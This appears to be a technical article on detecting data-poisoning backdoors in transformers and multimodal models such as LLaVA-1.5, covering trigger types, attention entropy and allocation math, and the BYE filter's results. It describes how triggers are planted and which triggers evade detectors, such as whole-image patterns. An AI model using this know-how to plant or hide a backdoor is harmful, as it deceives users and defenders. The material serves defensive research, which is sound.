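# Detecting backdoors in transformers from attention entropy and attention allocation

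## Backdoors, attention weights and the task of a detector

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour, trained into it by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. On all other inputs the network works as expected. Researchers first demonstrated backdoors in 2017, mostly in image classifiers, and have since planted them in language models and in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Most of these newer systems are transformers, which compute attention weights that set how strongly each piece of the input draws on every other piece. Several detectors search these weights for signs of a backdoor, on the assumption that a model that reacts to a trigger must somehow distinguish it from the rest of the input. Some measure how concentrated the weights are (attention entropy), and others measure how the weights are divided among parts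 of the input, such as the image and the user's question (attention allocation).

### How poisoned data creates a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor through the training data, by adding the trigger to some of the samples and replacing their correct answers with the output they want. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, did this to two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2.5, while fine-tuning them to answer questions about images and to write captions. They pasted a small black square into the centre of 10% of the training images, with sides one sixteenth as long as the image's shorter side, and changed the answer for each of those images to "Backdoor Attack!". After fine-tuning on science questions, LLaVA-1.5 answered 91.72% of ordinary test questions correctly and produced the attacker's sentence for 97.32%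 of the test images that carried the square.

Nothing about the training procedure has to change for this to work. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to make a total error, or loss, as small as possible, and poisoning merely adds terms to the total:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{\text{clean}} L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) \;+\; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}),\, y^\dagger\big)$$

Here *x* is a clean input with its correct answer *y*, *x̃* is an input with the trigger, and *y*† is the attacker's answer. The square is the only thing in the poisoned images that predicts the fixed sentence, so a model must respond to it to get any poisoned sample right. Doing so doesn't reduce accuracy on the clean samples, because none of them contain the square.

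Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the model performs about as well on clean inputs as a model without one. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, poisoned classifiers of handwritten digits and found that the error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also found that some groups of neurons in a backdoored traffic-sign model became active only when the trigger was in the picture. Their networks were convolutional and had no attention weights, but this second finding gave some reason to expect that a backdoor can be visible in a model's internal activity.

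The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that the attacker has altered. Experiments often use 10%, but attacks can succeed with far less. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to some 600,000 clean ones, and this was enough to make a face-recognition model give the attacker's chosen identity more than 90% of the time.

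### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from them and adds the result to what is already there. The running total for each token is called its residual stream. This addition matters for detection because once an early layer has copied information about a trigger into the residual stream of the token that produces the answer, later layers can use that information without putting any attention on the trigger.

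Attention heads do the copying between tokens. Each layer has several heads working side by side; the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A head turns every token's vector into three shorter ones, a query, a key and a value. To decide how much one token draws on another, it multiplies the query of the reading token with the key of the token it reads, which gives a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into weights by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the sum of the results. In the notation that Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, uses, with all queries stacked in a matrix *Q* and all keys in *K*,

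$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where *d*ₖ is the length of a key vector. The head's output for a token is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

Each row of the matrix *A*, called an attention row, contains the weights that one token gives, in one head, to all the tokens it can attend to. These weights sum to 1. In models that generate text, a token can attend to itself and the tokens before it. In BERT, an older language model used mainly for classification, every token can attend to the whole input.

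Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and raising the top score from 2 to 5 increases its weight to about 0.98. A head that has learned to give a trigger a high score can therefore put nearly all of a row's weight on it, which takes weight from the other tokens because each row sums to 1. But some tokens in ordinary inputs, often the first, also draw a large share of the weight (these are called attention sinks), so heavy concentration is not suspicious in itself.

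A vision transformer, which classifies pictures, cuts each picture into a grid of equal patches and turns each patch into a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 tokens. The model puts one more token in front, the CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. This token gathers information from the patches layer by layer, and the model predicts the class from the token's final vector. The CLS token's attention row therefore roughly shows which patches feed into the decision.

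A multimodal model runs the picture through a vision encoder, usually a vision transformer, and passes the resulting image tokens to a language model along with the text. LLaVA-1.5 always uses 576 image tokens in a 24 by 24 grid, one for each patch of the picture. On a square picture, the black square used by Rong and colleagues is one and a half patches wide and touches four of the 576 patches.

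Liu, Fang and Cong (2026), in *TCAP*, divide the whole prompt of such a model into system instructions, image and user text. They count the chat template's markers as system instructions, including those that wrap the user's question, because these stay the same from sample to sample. Like Rong and colleagues, they take their measurements at the first token of the answer, where the model begins either a real answer or the attacker's sentence.

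### Forms of trigger

A black square is the simplest trigger, but attackers have many others. A trigger's form, or morphology, affects how many tokens it touches.

Researchers usually call a small patch a BadNet trigger, after the work of Gu and colleagues, who used triggers such as a yellow square the size of a sticky note to make a model read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Blend, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second image *k* faintly into the whole picture *x*, which becomes α*k* + (1 − α)*x* for some small α. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) introduces SIG, which adds a weak sine wave that appears as faint vertical stripes. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) bends the picture slightly along a fixed, smooth pattern. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduces FTrojan, which alters some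 of the picture's frequency components and so makes tiny changes to pixels all over the image. All of these triggers except the patch can affect every image token at once.

In text, the attacker can insert a word or short phrase as the trigger. Lyu gives the example of a glowing film review that a backdoored model classifies as negative when "Entirely" is added at the front. A subtler attack, HiddenKiller, uses the structure of the sentence as the trigger instead of any single word. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes how a paraphrasing network rewrites clean text into a rare structure while keeping its meaning. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) gives the pattern as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase as subject, a verb phrase and a full stop. "When the lights came up, the audience left" would fit this pattern.

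Barni and colleagues designed SIG to leave the labels unchanged, so that someone inspecting the data would find no wrong ones. They added the wave only to images already in the class they wanted the model to predict, and they had to alter a much larger share of that class, typically 20% to 40%. When Liu and colleagues tested their detector against SIG, they did change the labels, as with the black square. Changing the labels makes the backdoor easier to learn.

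### What the defender holds

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean any of three tasks, and a method that does one well may be useless for another. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) separates the tasks by what the defender can inspect.

A company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload has the training set, and its job is to find the poisoned samples, remove them and train again. Having the triggered samples is an advantage, even if the company does not know which ones they are. It can fine-tune a model on the whole set, measure the attention on every sample and look for a group whose attention differs from the rest.

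An operator running a finished model receives inputs one at a time and must decide whether each one carries a trigger. There may be no other triggered input to compare it with, so the operator must set the alarm threshold beforehand, often from clean data alone. Speed also matters. Guo and colleagues mention self-driving cars, where a detector has to decide in time for the car to act.

A defender who downloads a model from a public repository has the parameters and perhaps some clean data, and wants to know whether the model is safe to use. Gu and colleagues had this situation in mind when they warned about the supply chain of pre-trained models. The defender can't filter the training data, because the attacker trained the model and keeps the data. This is the hardest setting for an attention-based method, because the abnormal attention may appear only when the trigger is present, and the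 defender has never seen the trigger.

Filtering a training set and checking inputs at run time are both sample-level detection, because each verdict concerns one sample or input. Vetting a downloaded model is model-level detection, which gives a single verdict for the whole model. In every case the defender must be able to read the model's internal values, so a customer who can only send prompts to someone else's model and read the replies cannot use attention weights.

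### Measuring a detector's success

Rong and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 samples for three of their four datasets. Suppose 1,000 samples in such a set are poisoned, and a filter flags 950 samples, 900 of which are poisoned.

| Measure | What it counts | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | share of flagged samples that are poisoned | 900 / 950 = 94.7% |
| Recall (true positive rate) | share of poisoned samples that the filter flags | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
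| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 92.3% |
| False positive rate | share of clean samples that the filter flags | 50 / 9,000 = 0.56% |

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so a filter cannot earn a good score by flagging everything.

Good numbers in this table do not guarantee a safe model. The filter left 100 poisoned samples among 9,050, a poisoning rate of 1.1%, and Chen and colleagues got their backdoor to work at a far lower rate. Studies of filters therefore also retrain the model on the samples the filter kept and report the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. In classification, Guo and colleagues leave out test inputs that already belong to the attacker's target class, because classifying them correctly would count as a successful attack even without a backdoor. The retrained model's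 accuracy on clean inputs matters too, because a filter that removes too many good samples also harms the model.

Precision also depends on how common poisoned samples are. If the same detector checked inputs at run time and only one in 10,000 carried a trigger, a false positive rate of 0.56% would produce about 56 false alarms for each triggered input. Precision measured at 10% poisoning is therefore a poor estimate of precision in that setting.

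All of these figures assume a fixed threshold between "clean" and "suspicious", but the area under the curve (AUC) does not. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned sample gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC also applies to model-level detection, with backdoored and clean models in place of samples. A detector with a high AUC can still fail in practice if its users cannot find the right threshold.

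### Splitting scores into groups without labels

A defender who filters a training set has a score for every sample but no labels to set a threshold with. The common solution is a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the scores as a blend of several bell curves and looks for the curves that fit best:

$$p(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_k, \sigma_k^2)$$

Each curve has a centre μ, a width σ and a weight π, the share of samples that belong to it. The fitting starts from a rough guess at these values and then repeats two steps until the curves stop changing. The first step computes the probability that each sample came from each curve. The second recalculates every curve from the samples, counting each sample in proportion to its probability of belonging to that curve. If 10% of the samples are poisoned and their scores are separate from the rest, one curve should end up covering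 them, with a weight near 0.1.

The curves' weights affect how a score is classified. If two equally wide curves have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a score halfway between their centres has a 90% chance of belonging to the larger group.

The method separates samples into groups but does not identify which group is poisoned. The detector's designer decides that it must be the smaller group, or the one with the lower entropy. A mixture of two curves will also split the scores of a clean dataset in two, unless the detector first checks the gap between the curves. Two curves do not always suit a poisoned dataset either. Liu and colleagues found that the hump from the poisoned samples was often too faint to detect with a fixed pair of curves, so they fit mixtures of one to five curves for each attention head and chose among them using a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra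 curves.

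## How attention entropy and attention allocation are calculated and related

A detector has to reduce each attention row to one or a few scores before it can sort samples into groups. Attention entropy and attention allocation are two such scores. They are not always independent, because one common way of calculating entropy over the image tokens also depends on the image's share of the row. Papers do not always make clear whether they calculate it that way.

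### Shannon entropy

Suppose *n* tokens have weights *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that sum to 1. Their Shannon entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

A token with zero weight adds nothing to the sum. Tom Leinster's mathematics book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) proves that the entropy is 0 only when a single token holds all the weight, and reaches its maximum, ln *n*, only when all tokens have equal weight. For the 576 image tokens of LLaVA-1.5, the maximum is ln 576, or 6.36. Attention spread equally over 200 of them, with none on the rest, has an entropy of ln 200, or 5.30. If it is spread equally over only four, the entropy is ln 4, or 1.39.

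Entropy values are easier to interpret when converted to a number of tokens. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of tokens, which is how many equally weighted tokens would have the same entropy. An entropy of 4.0 corresponds to about 55 tokens. Ecologists use the same quantity to measure the diversity of a community, with species in place of tokens.

The maximum entropy depends on the number of tokens, so a threshold that suits one model may be useless for another. An entropy of 5.2 is close to the maximum of 5.28 for a vision transformer with 196 patches, but in LLaVA-1.5 it is equivalent to attention spread evenly over about a third of the image. The base of the logarithm matters less, because using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm multiplies every value by 1.44, which changes the thresholds but not the order of the samples.

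Entropy also doesn't depend on which tokens hold the weight. If a user asks about a road sign that covers four patches, a head may spread all its image attention evenly over those four and get an entropy of 1.39, the same value it would get if it attended that way to a trigger covering those patches. Low entropy therefore suggests a backdoor only if ordinary questions rarely produce it.

### Allocation and the chain rule

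To calculate the allocation, a detector adds up the weights in each part of the input. If *a*ᵢ is the weight on token *i* and *S*꜀ is the set of tokens in part *c*, the share of that part is

$$\alpha_c = \sum_{i \in S_c} a_i$$

Liu and colleagues divide the input into system instructions, image and user text, for which a row's attention allocations might be 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

The allocation leaves out how the weight spreads inside each part. Dividing the weights in a part by its share gives that information as a distribution of its own, *p*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ/α꜀, which sums to 1 within the part. Every weight is then a product, *a*ᵢ = α꜀*p*ᵢ, and its logarithm is a sum, ln α꜀ + ln *p*ᵢ. Putting this into the formula for the entropy of the full row gives

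$$H(a) = -\sum_c \sum_{i \in S_c} \alpha_c\, p_i \left(\ln \alpha_c + \ln p_i\right) = H(\alpha) + \sum_c \alpha_c\, H\!\left(p^{(c)}\right)$$

because the *p*ᵢ in each part sum to 1. This is the chain rule. The entropy of a full row equals the entropy of the allocation plus the entropies within the parts, each multiplied by that part's share.

Suppose the row with shares of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 puts all of its system attention on one token, perhaps an attention sink, and spreads its image attention evenly over 200 tokens and its text attention evenly over ten. The entropies within the parts are 0, 5.30 and 2.30. The allocation has an entropy of 1.03, so the row's entropy is 1.03 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 5.30 + 0.2 × 2.30 = 4.14.

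If 0.3 of the weight moves from the image to the sink, the allocation becomes 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The row's entropy falls to 2.47, even though the attention within each part is as spread out as before. A detector using only full-row entropy could not distinguish this row from one that had concentrated on a small patch.

The entropy of the allocation is also a poor measure of shifts in attention between parts. It falls only from 1.03 to 0.95 in this example, and it would not change at all if two parts exchanged their shares. A detector has to keep the shares themselves to register such shifts.

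### Raw and renormalised image weights

Most entropy-based detectors for multimodal models use only the weights on the image tokens. These do not sum to 1. They sum to the image share, written *m* below, and the rest of the row goes to the text and the system instructions. A detector can divide the image weights by *m* before taking the entropy, which gives *H*(*p*), the entropy within the image. Or it can put the raw weights straight into the formula:

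$$-\sum_{i} m p_i \ln (m p_i) = m\,H(p) - m \ln m$$

The right-hand side is the image's contribution to the chain rule, and it mixes the two signals. A fall in raw entropy can mean that attention within the image has become more concentrated, that the image receives less attention overall, or both. When the entropy within the image is above 1, raw entropy rises with *m*. Raw entropy also can't be converted into an effective number of tokens. If half of the row is spread evenly over 200 image tokens, the raw entropy is 3.00, and raising *e* to that power gives about 20 rather than 200.

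Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026) renormalise the attention weights in *EntropyScan*, a method for testing whole models, because raw weights depend heavily on the total attention the image gets, and they wanted to isolate the pattern of attention within the image. Liu and colleagues use raw weights when they analyse why entropy misses some triggers.

It is less clear whether Rong and colleagues normalised the image attention before taking its entropy. Their introduction describes the entropy of a "normalized attention distribution", but their equations average the attention over the heads of a layer and then take the entropy, without dividing by the image share. Later researchers have interpreted the method both ways. Liu and colleagues analysed it using image weights that sum to less than 1, while Ge and colleagues used normalised weights when they adapted it to compare with their own method.

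A baseline result suggests that Rong and colleagues renormalised the attention weights. The baseline flagged every sample with an average entropy below 4.5, and it reached an F1 of 71.5% on science questions with LLaVA-1.5. With 10% of the samples poisoned, an F1 that high requires at least nine in ten clean samples to score 4.5 or more. With raw weights and natural logarithms, a sample can reach 4.5 only if the image gets about two thirds of the attention on average, even when that attention is spread evenly over all 576 image tokens. If it is spread over 200 tokens, the image needs 82%. Renormalised weights reach 4.5 with an effective number of 90 tokens, whatever the image's share of the attention.

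### Four cases with 576 image tokens

The difference between the two versions is easiest to see in simple cases. The table starts with an ordinary row that gives half its weight to the image, spread evenly over 200 tokens. Each other row changes one thing.

| Case | Image share *m* | Image tokens with equal weight | Raw entropy | Renormalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 0.5 | 200 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
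| Attention locked onto a small patch | 0.5 | 4 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| Attention drawn to a whole-image trigger | 0.5 | 576 | 3.52 | 6.36 |
| Attention moved away from the image | 0.2 | 200 | 1.38 | 5.30 |

The small patch sharply lowers both versions but does not change the image share, so a detector that measured only allocation would miss the patch.

A whole-image trigger, such as a faint pattern blended into the picture, raises both versions of the entropy, so a detector that looks for low entropy will rank the poisoned sample as cleaner than the clean one. Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a general formula. If a head gives the image a share *m* of its attention and divides that share only among the *k* tokens that hold the trigger, its raw entropy is at most *m* ln(*k*/*m*). This limit is low when *k* is 4 and highest when *k* is 576. Real heads may also attend to image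 tokens outside the trigger, which the formula doesn't account for. The rise in entropy also depends on the starting point, and the whole-image trigger would have changed nothing if the ordinary row had already covered all 576 tokens.

When attention moves away from the image, the renormalised entropy stays at 5.30 because the spread within the image is the same. Only the image share and the raw entropy change. The raw entropy of 1.38 is close to the small patch's 1.04, so a detector using raw weights might flag this row as attention collapse even though attention within the image is no more concentrated. A backdoor could cause this shift away from the image, but so could a harmless question that the model can answer from the text alone.

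Raw entropy can also rise when attention collapses. Suppose a head normally spreads 10% of its weight evenly over 200 image tokens, and a trigger makes it spread 60% evenly over the four tokens of a patch. Attention has clearly collapsed, and the renormalised entropy falls from 5.30 to 1.39. But the raw entropy rises from 0.76 to 1.14, because the larger image share outweighs the loss of spread.

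Renormalising also has a weakness. A head that gives the image 0.1% of its weight, split evenly over four tokens, gets the same entropy of 1.39 as a head that splits 90% evenly over those tokens, although the first can hardly affect the answer through them. The first head's raw entropy is close to zero. Recording the image share and the renormalised entropy as separate scores avoids both problems, and the raw entropy can still be calculated from the two.

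### What averaging over heads hides

LLaVA-1.5 has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer. Rong and colleagues average the attention of the heads in each layer into a single map and calculate that map's entropy. This averaging can hide a head that reacts strongly to a trigger.

Suppose that all 32 heads in a layer attend evenly to the 576 image tokens, and that a trigger makes one head attend evenly to only four of them. Assume also that every head gives the image the same share of its attention, and that the weights are renormalised over the image tokens. The triggered head's entropy falls from 6.36 to 1.39. In the averaged map, however, the four tokens hold only about 3.8% of the weight, because the other 31 heads still attend evenly to all 576. The averaged map's entropy therefore falls only from 6.36 to 6.32 (about 0.03 before rounding). Normal variation between pictures could easily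 be that large.

The entropy of the averaged map falls further when more heads focus on the patch. With eight of the 32 heads focused on it, the entropy falls by 0.71.

Detection also improves if the head that reacts to the trigger gives the image much more weight than the other heads do, because averaging raw weights gives that head more influence. Suppose 31 heads each put 5% of their weight on the image, spread evenly, and the remaining head puts 90% on the four trigger tokens. That head then supplies 37% of the layer's attention to the image. After renormalisation, the averaged map has an entropy of 5.16, a fall of 1.19. An averaged map can therefore reveal a trigger that few heads respond to, provided those heads supply a large share of the layer's attention to the image.

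Ge and colleagues instead calculate the entropy of each head and then average the 32 results. In the example with equal image shares, this average falls by 0.16, which is small but more than four times the change in the averaged map's entropy. The entropy of an averaged map is never lower than the average of the separate entropies, and it can be far higher. If each of 32 heads put all its image attention on a different token, every head would have an entropy of 0, but the averaged map would have an entropy of ln 32, or 3.47.

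Averaging over heads also weakens the signal from attention allocation. If one head in 32 raises its share of attention on the image from 0.5 to 0.9, the layer's average rises by only 0.0125. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, and Liu and colleagues found that a trigger makes some heads attend less to the system instructions and others attend more. When they replaced the selected heads in their detector with an average over all the heads in each layer, its F1 on InternVL2.5 fell from 98.3% to 43.0%.

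### Tsallis and Rényi entropy

Shannon entropy is one member of two larger families of formulas, each with an adjustable parameter *q*:

$$S_q(p) = \frac{1}{q-1}\left(1 - \sum_i p_i^q\right) \qquad\qquad R_q(p) = \frac{1}{1-q}\,\ln \sum_i p_i^q$$

*S* is Tsallis entropy and *R* is Rényi entropy, and both approach Shannon entropy as *q* approaches 1. Rényi published *R* in 1961. The physicist Constantino Tsallis proposed *S* in 1988, although *Entropy and Diversity* traces it to a 1967 paper by Havrda and Charvát.

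*Introduction to Nonextensive Statistical Mechanics and Thermodynamics* retraces Tsallis's reasoning. Some physical systems depend mostly on rare events and others on common ones. Raising each probability *p*ᵢ to a power *q* gives more weight to one kind or the other, depending on *q*. An entropy should not depend on the order of the events, so it is natural to add these powers together. The simplest formula that uses this sum and gives 0 when one event is certain is a constant times one minus the sum.

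At *q* = 2, the value Ge and colleagues use, Tsallis entropy becomes 1 − Σ*p*ᵢ², which is the probability that two tokens drawn at random according to their attention weights are different. Attention spread evenly over four tokens gives 0.75, and attention spread evenly over 200 gives 0.995. Rényi entropy at *q* = 2 is −ln Σ*p*ᵢ², which equals Shannon entropy when all tokens that receive attention have equal weight.

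The formulas differ when the weights are uneven. Squaring halves a weight of 0.5 but divides a weight of 0.001 by a thousand, so at *q* = 2 the largest weights dominate the sum. When *q* is above 1, both formulas respond more than Shannon entropy to the few tokens with the most attention, and less to the many with little. The opposite holds when *q* is below 1. *Nonextensive statistical mechanics* calls *q* a "biasing parameter" for this reason. As *q* approaches infinity, Rényi entropy approaches a value that depends only on the largest weight.

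| Image attention | Shannon | Rényi, *q* = 2 | Tsallis, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over 200 tokens | 5.30 | 5.30 | 0.995 |
| Half on 4 tokens, half over 200 others | 4.04 | 2.75 | 0.936 |
| 90% on 4 tokens, 10% over 16 others | 1.85 | 1.59 | 0.797 |
| 90% on 4 tokens, 10% over 572 others | 2.21 | 1.60 | 0.797 |

When half of the attention moves to a small patch, Rényi entropy falls twice as far as Shannon entropy. The last two rows of the table differ only in how the remaining 10% of the attention spreads. Shannon entropy changes clearly between these rows, while the other two measures hardly change.

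Ge and colleagues got better results with Tsallis entropy than with the other two. They say they chose it because it is more sensitive to the tail of the distribution, meaning the many tokens with small weights. But at *q* = 2, its formula makes it less sensitive to them.

Averaging more likely explains the advantage. For any one distribution, Tsallis and Rényi entropy at the same *q* are increasing functions of each other, so they rank single attention maps identically. Their rankings can differ only after a detector averages them over heads or generated tokens. At *q* = 2, Tsallis entropy is just below 1 for all widely spread maps. It changes by only 0.0025 when a head goes from 200 evenly weighted tokens to 400, but by 0.245, about a hundred times as much, when a head collapses from 200 tokens to four. In Shannon entropy, the change from the collapse is less than six times as large as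 the change from 200 tokens to 400. An average of Tsallis entropies therefore depends mostly on the few concentrated heads, which would help if those are the heads that a backdoor alters.

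## Filtering poisoned images by low attention entropy

Rong and colleagues built Believe Your Eyes (BYE), a filter based on the entropy of image attention. A company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data can use BYE without any clean data for comparison, because the signal comes from a model fine-tuned on the suspect data.

### Attention collapse

The idea came from attention maps of LLaVA-1.5. When the model answered a question about a clean picture, its attention covered the parts relevant to the answer and stayed fairly stable from layer to layer. If the picture contained the black square, attention shifted over successive layers to the square and largely away from the rest of the picture. Rong and colleagues call this attention collapse. It appeared only in certain layers, so BYE has to select which layers to use.

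SentiNet, an earlier detector for convolutional classifiers, relied on a similar effect, in which a small region dominates the network's activity. The collapse also shows where the trigger is, so a defender can use it to disable the trigger. *PurMM*, a later method by Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Rong, suppresses image tokens with anomalous attention while the model is in use.

### From attention weights to a verdict

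The first fine-tuning run is ordinary. In the experiments, it made three passes over the data with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The fine-tuned model then processes every training sample once more. At the first token of each answer, BYE averages the image attention over the heads in each layer and calculates the entropy of the average, probably after renormalising the weights. With LLaVA-1.5, each sample has 32 entropies, one per layer.

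BYE next looks for layers where the samples fall into two groups. It fits a mixture of two bell curves to each layer's entropies and calculates the Bimodal Separation Index (BSI):

$$\mathrm{BSI} = \frac{|\mu_1 - \mu_2|}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}}$$

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the centres of the two curves, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their widths. If the centres are 5.2 and 4.0 and the widths are 0.4 and 0.3, the index is the gap of 1.2 divided by 0.5, which is 2.4. BYE keeps every layer with an index of at least 2.0. The formula does not include the curves' weights, so a layer can qualify whether the smaller group holds 40% of the samples or 1%.

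Each sample's final score is its average entropy over the selected layers. BYE fits two curves to these scores and removes all samples in the lower-entropy group. The company then fine-tunes again on the remaining samples.

Selecting layers matters because an average over all of them dilutes the signal. If a trigger lowers the entropy by 1.5 in eight layers out of 32 and does nothing in the others, the average over all 32 falls by less than 0.4, while the average over the eight falls by the full 1.5. Rong and colleagues measured the effect by varying the threshold on ScienceQA, a set of 6,218 science questions, about 621 of them poisoned. The counts in the table follow from the precision and recall in their paper:

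| BSI threshold | Poisoned samples removed | Clean samples removed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all layers) | 591 | 637 | 63.9% |
| 0.5 | 587 | 279 | 79.0% |
| 1.0 | 563 | 18 | 93.7% |
| 1.5 | 564 | 13 | 94.2% |
| 2.0 | 588 | 7 | 96.7% |
| 2.5 | 594 | 20 | 96.2% |
| 3.0 | no layer qualified | | |

Almost all of the gain is in precision, which rises from 48% without layer selection to 99% at a threshold of 2.0. BYE finds about 95% of the poisoned samples in both cases.

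Thresholds from 1.0 to 2.5 work reasonably well on this dataset, but the threshold can't go much higher. The best layer's separation index was only between 2.5 and 3.0, even though the backdoor was strong and a tenth of the data was poisoned. If a backdoor separated the groups a third less clearly, BYE would have no layer to use. A defender would not know whether to lower the threshold then, because choosing it by F1 requires labels.

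The final split also has to adapt to the data. When Rong and colleagues replaced it with a fixed cut-off of 4.5, F1 ranged from 26.6% to 72.1% across their models and datasets. The clustering method mattered much less. K-means, a simpler algorithm that assigns each sample to the nearer of two centres, came within 0.3 points of the Gaussian mixture in six of eight comparisons.

### Results with the black square

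The main experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, with the black square in 10% of the training images. Besides ScienceQA, the datasets were IconQA (questions about diagrams), RSVQA (questions about satellite images) and Flickr30k (captions for everyday photographs). The last two columns give the attack success rate before filtering and after retraining on the filtered data.

| Model | Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 | Attack success before | After |
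|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | ScienceQA | 98.82% | 94.69% | 96.71% | 97.32% | 0.05% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | IconQA | 99.87% | 86.40% | 92.65% | 87.85% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 95.82% | 80.30% | 87.38% | 82.80% | 1.40% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | RSVQA | 99.80% | 99.40% | 99.60% | 99.90% | 0.00% |
| InternVL2.5 | ScienceQA | 92.40% | 97.91% | 95.08% | 97.12% | 8.97% |
| InternVL2.5 | IconQA | 98.91% | 91.00% | 94.79% | 92.13% | 6.87% |
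| InternVL2.5 | Flickr30k | 95.74% | 82.00% | 88.34% | 76.60% | 12.40% |
| InternVL2.5 | RSVQA | 99.11% | 99.80% | 99.45% | 99.76% | 7.18% |

The retrained models' scores on clean inputs stayed within three points of the unfiltered models' on every dataset. Dropping a random fifth of the training samples instead only lowered LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate on ScienceQA from 97.32% to 97.12%. ZIP, a method that tries to remove triggers from each test image, lowered that rate to 66.48% but also cut accuracy on clean questions from 91.72% to 79.97%. Liu and colleagues later ran BYE against a patch trigger on InternVL2.5 and ScienceQA and got an F1 of 97.9%, slightly better than the original result.

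In seven of the eight cases, BYE's recall is less than three percentage points from the original attack success rate. On Flickr30k, the square worked on 83% of test images with LLaVA-1.5, and BYE found 80% of the poisoned training samples. On RSVQA, the square nearly always worked, and BYE found nearly all of the poisoned samples. The samples BYE misses are therefore probably ones where the model does not react to the square, so its attention does not collapse.

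This would also explain why the missed samples did so little harm to LLaVA-1.5. On Flickr30k, BYE left 197 poisoned samples among about 9,160, a poisoning rate of 2.2%, yet the retrained model gave the attacker's sentence for only 1.4% of triggered images. If the first model had learned little from those samples, the retrained model probably learned little from them as well.

With other attacks, the poisoned samples that a filter misses can be enough to keep the backdoor working. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that compares images and texts using ready-made encoders, without training the model under attack. The filter detected 91% of the poisoned samples from an attack called ToxicTextCLIP. In a separate check, removing only the detected samples left the attack success rate at 79%, while removing every poisoned sample lowered it to 1.6%.

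InternVL2.5 kept more of its backdoor than LLaVA-1.5 did, and missed samples probably don't fully explain why. On RSVQA, BYE missed only two of the 1,000 poisoned samples, but the retrained model still gave the attacker's answer for 7.18% of triggered images. Two samples in about 9,000 is a poisoning rate of 0.02%, and *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that even 0.1% was too little to plant a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model. The second fine-tuning of InternVL2.5 may have started from the backdoored model rather than the original, which could explain the result. The description of BYE is consistent with either starting point. A company using the method would be safer starting from the original model.

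### Moved, textured and multiple patches

Rong and colleagues also tested the black square at a random position in each image, using ScienceQA and the same poisoning rate. Precision and recall were both about 93%. (The paper reports an F1 of 93.56%, but its precision and recall imply 93.0%.) Entropy does not depend on position, so changing the trigger's position should not matter much.

BYE performed worse on a checkerboard patch of the same size. Recall was 95.81%, but precision fell to 80.10% because BYE discarded about 150 clean samples instead of seven. The F1 was 87.22%. The attack still succeeded only 0.04% of the time on the retrained model.

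The multiple patches were meant to evade the filter by spreading attention over several places. In the harder version, with patches at fixed points on a grid across the image, precision was 78.81%, recall 88.56% and F1 83.40%, and 1.16% of attacks succeeded after retraining. Entropy grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, which helps explain why the evasion did not work better. If a model spreads its image attention evenly over nine patches of four tokens each, the entropy is ln 36, or 3.58. That is well above the 1.39 for a single patch but far below the 5.30 for attention spread evenly over 200 tokens. The model may also learn to attend to only one or two patches, since any of them is enough to predict the attacker's sentence.

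A simpler way to defeat BYE is to use a trigger that covers the whole image. Liu and colleagues found that such triggers evade BYE, and that it also performs poorly against patch triggers on some newer models.

### Poison that is too rare to form a group

BYE assumes that the samples with low entropy are the poisoned ones and that there are enough of them to form a group. It drops the group with lower entropy, whatever its size, so in principle it could work even if the attacker had poisoned more than half of the dataset.

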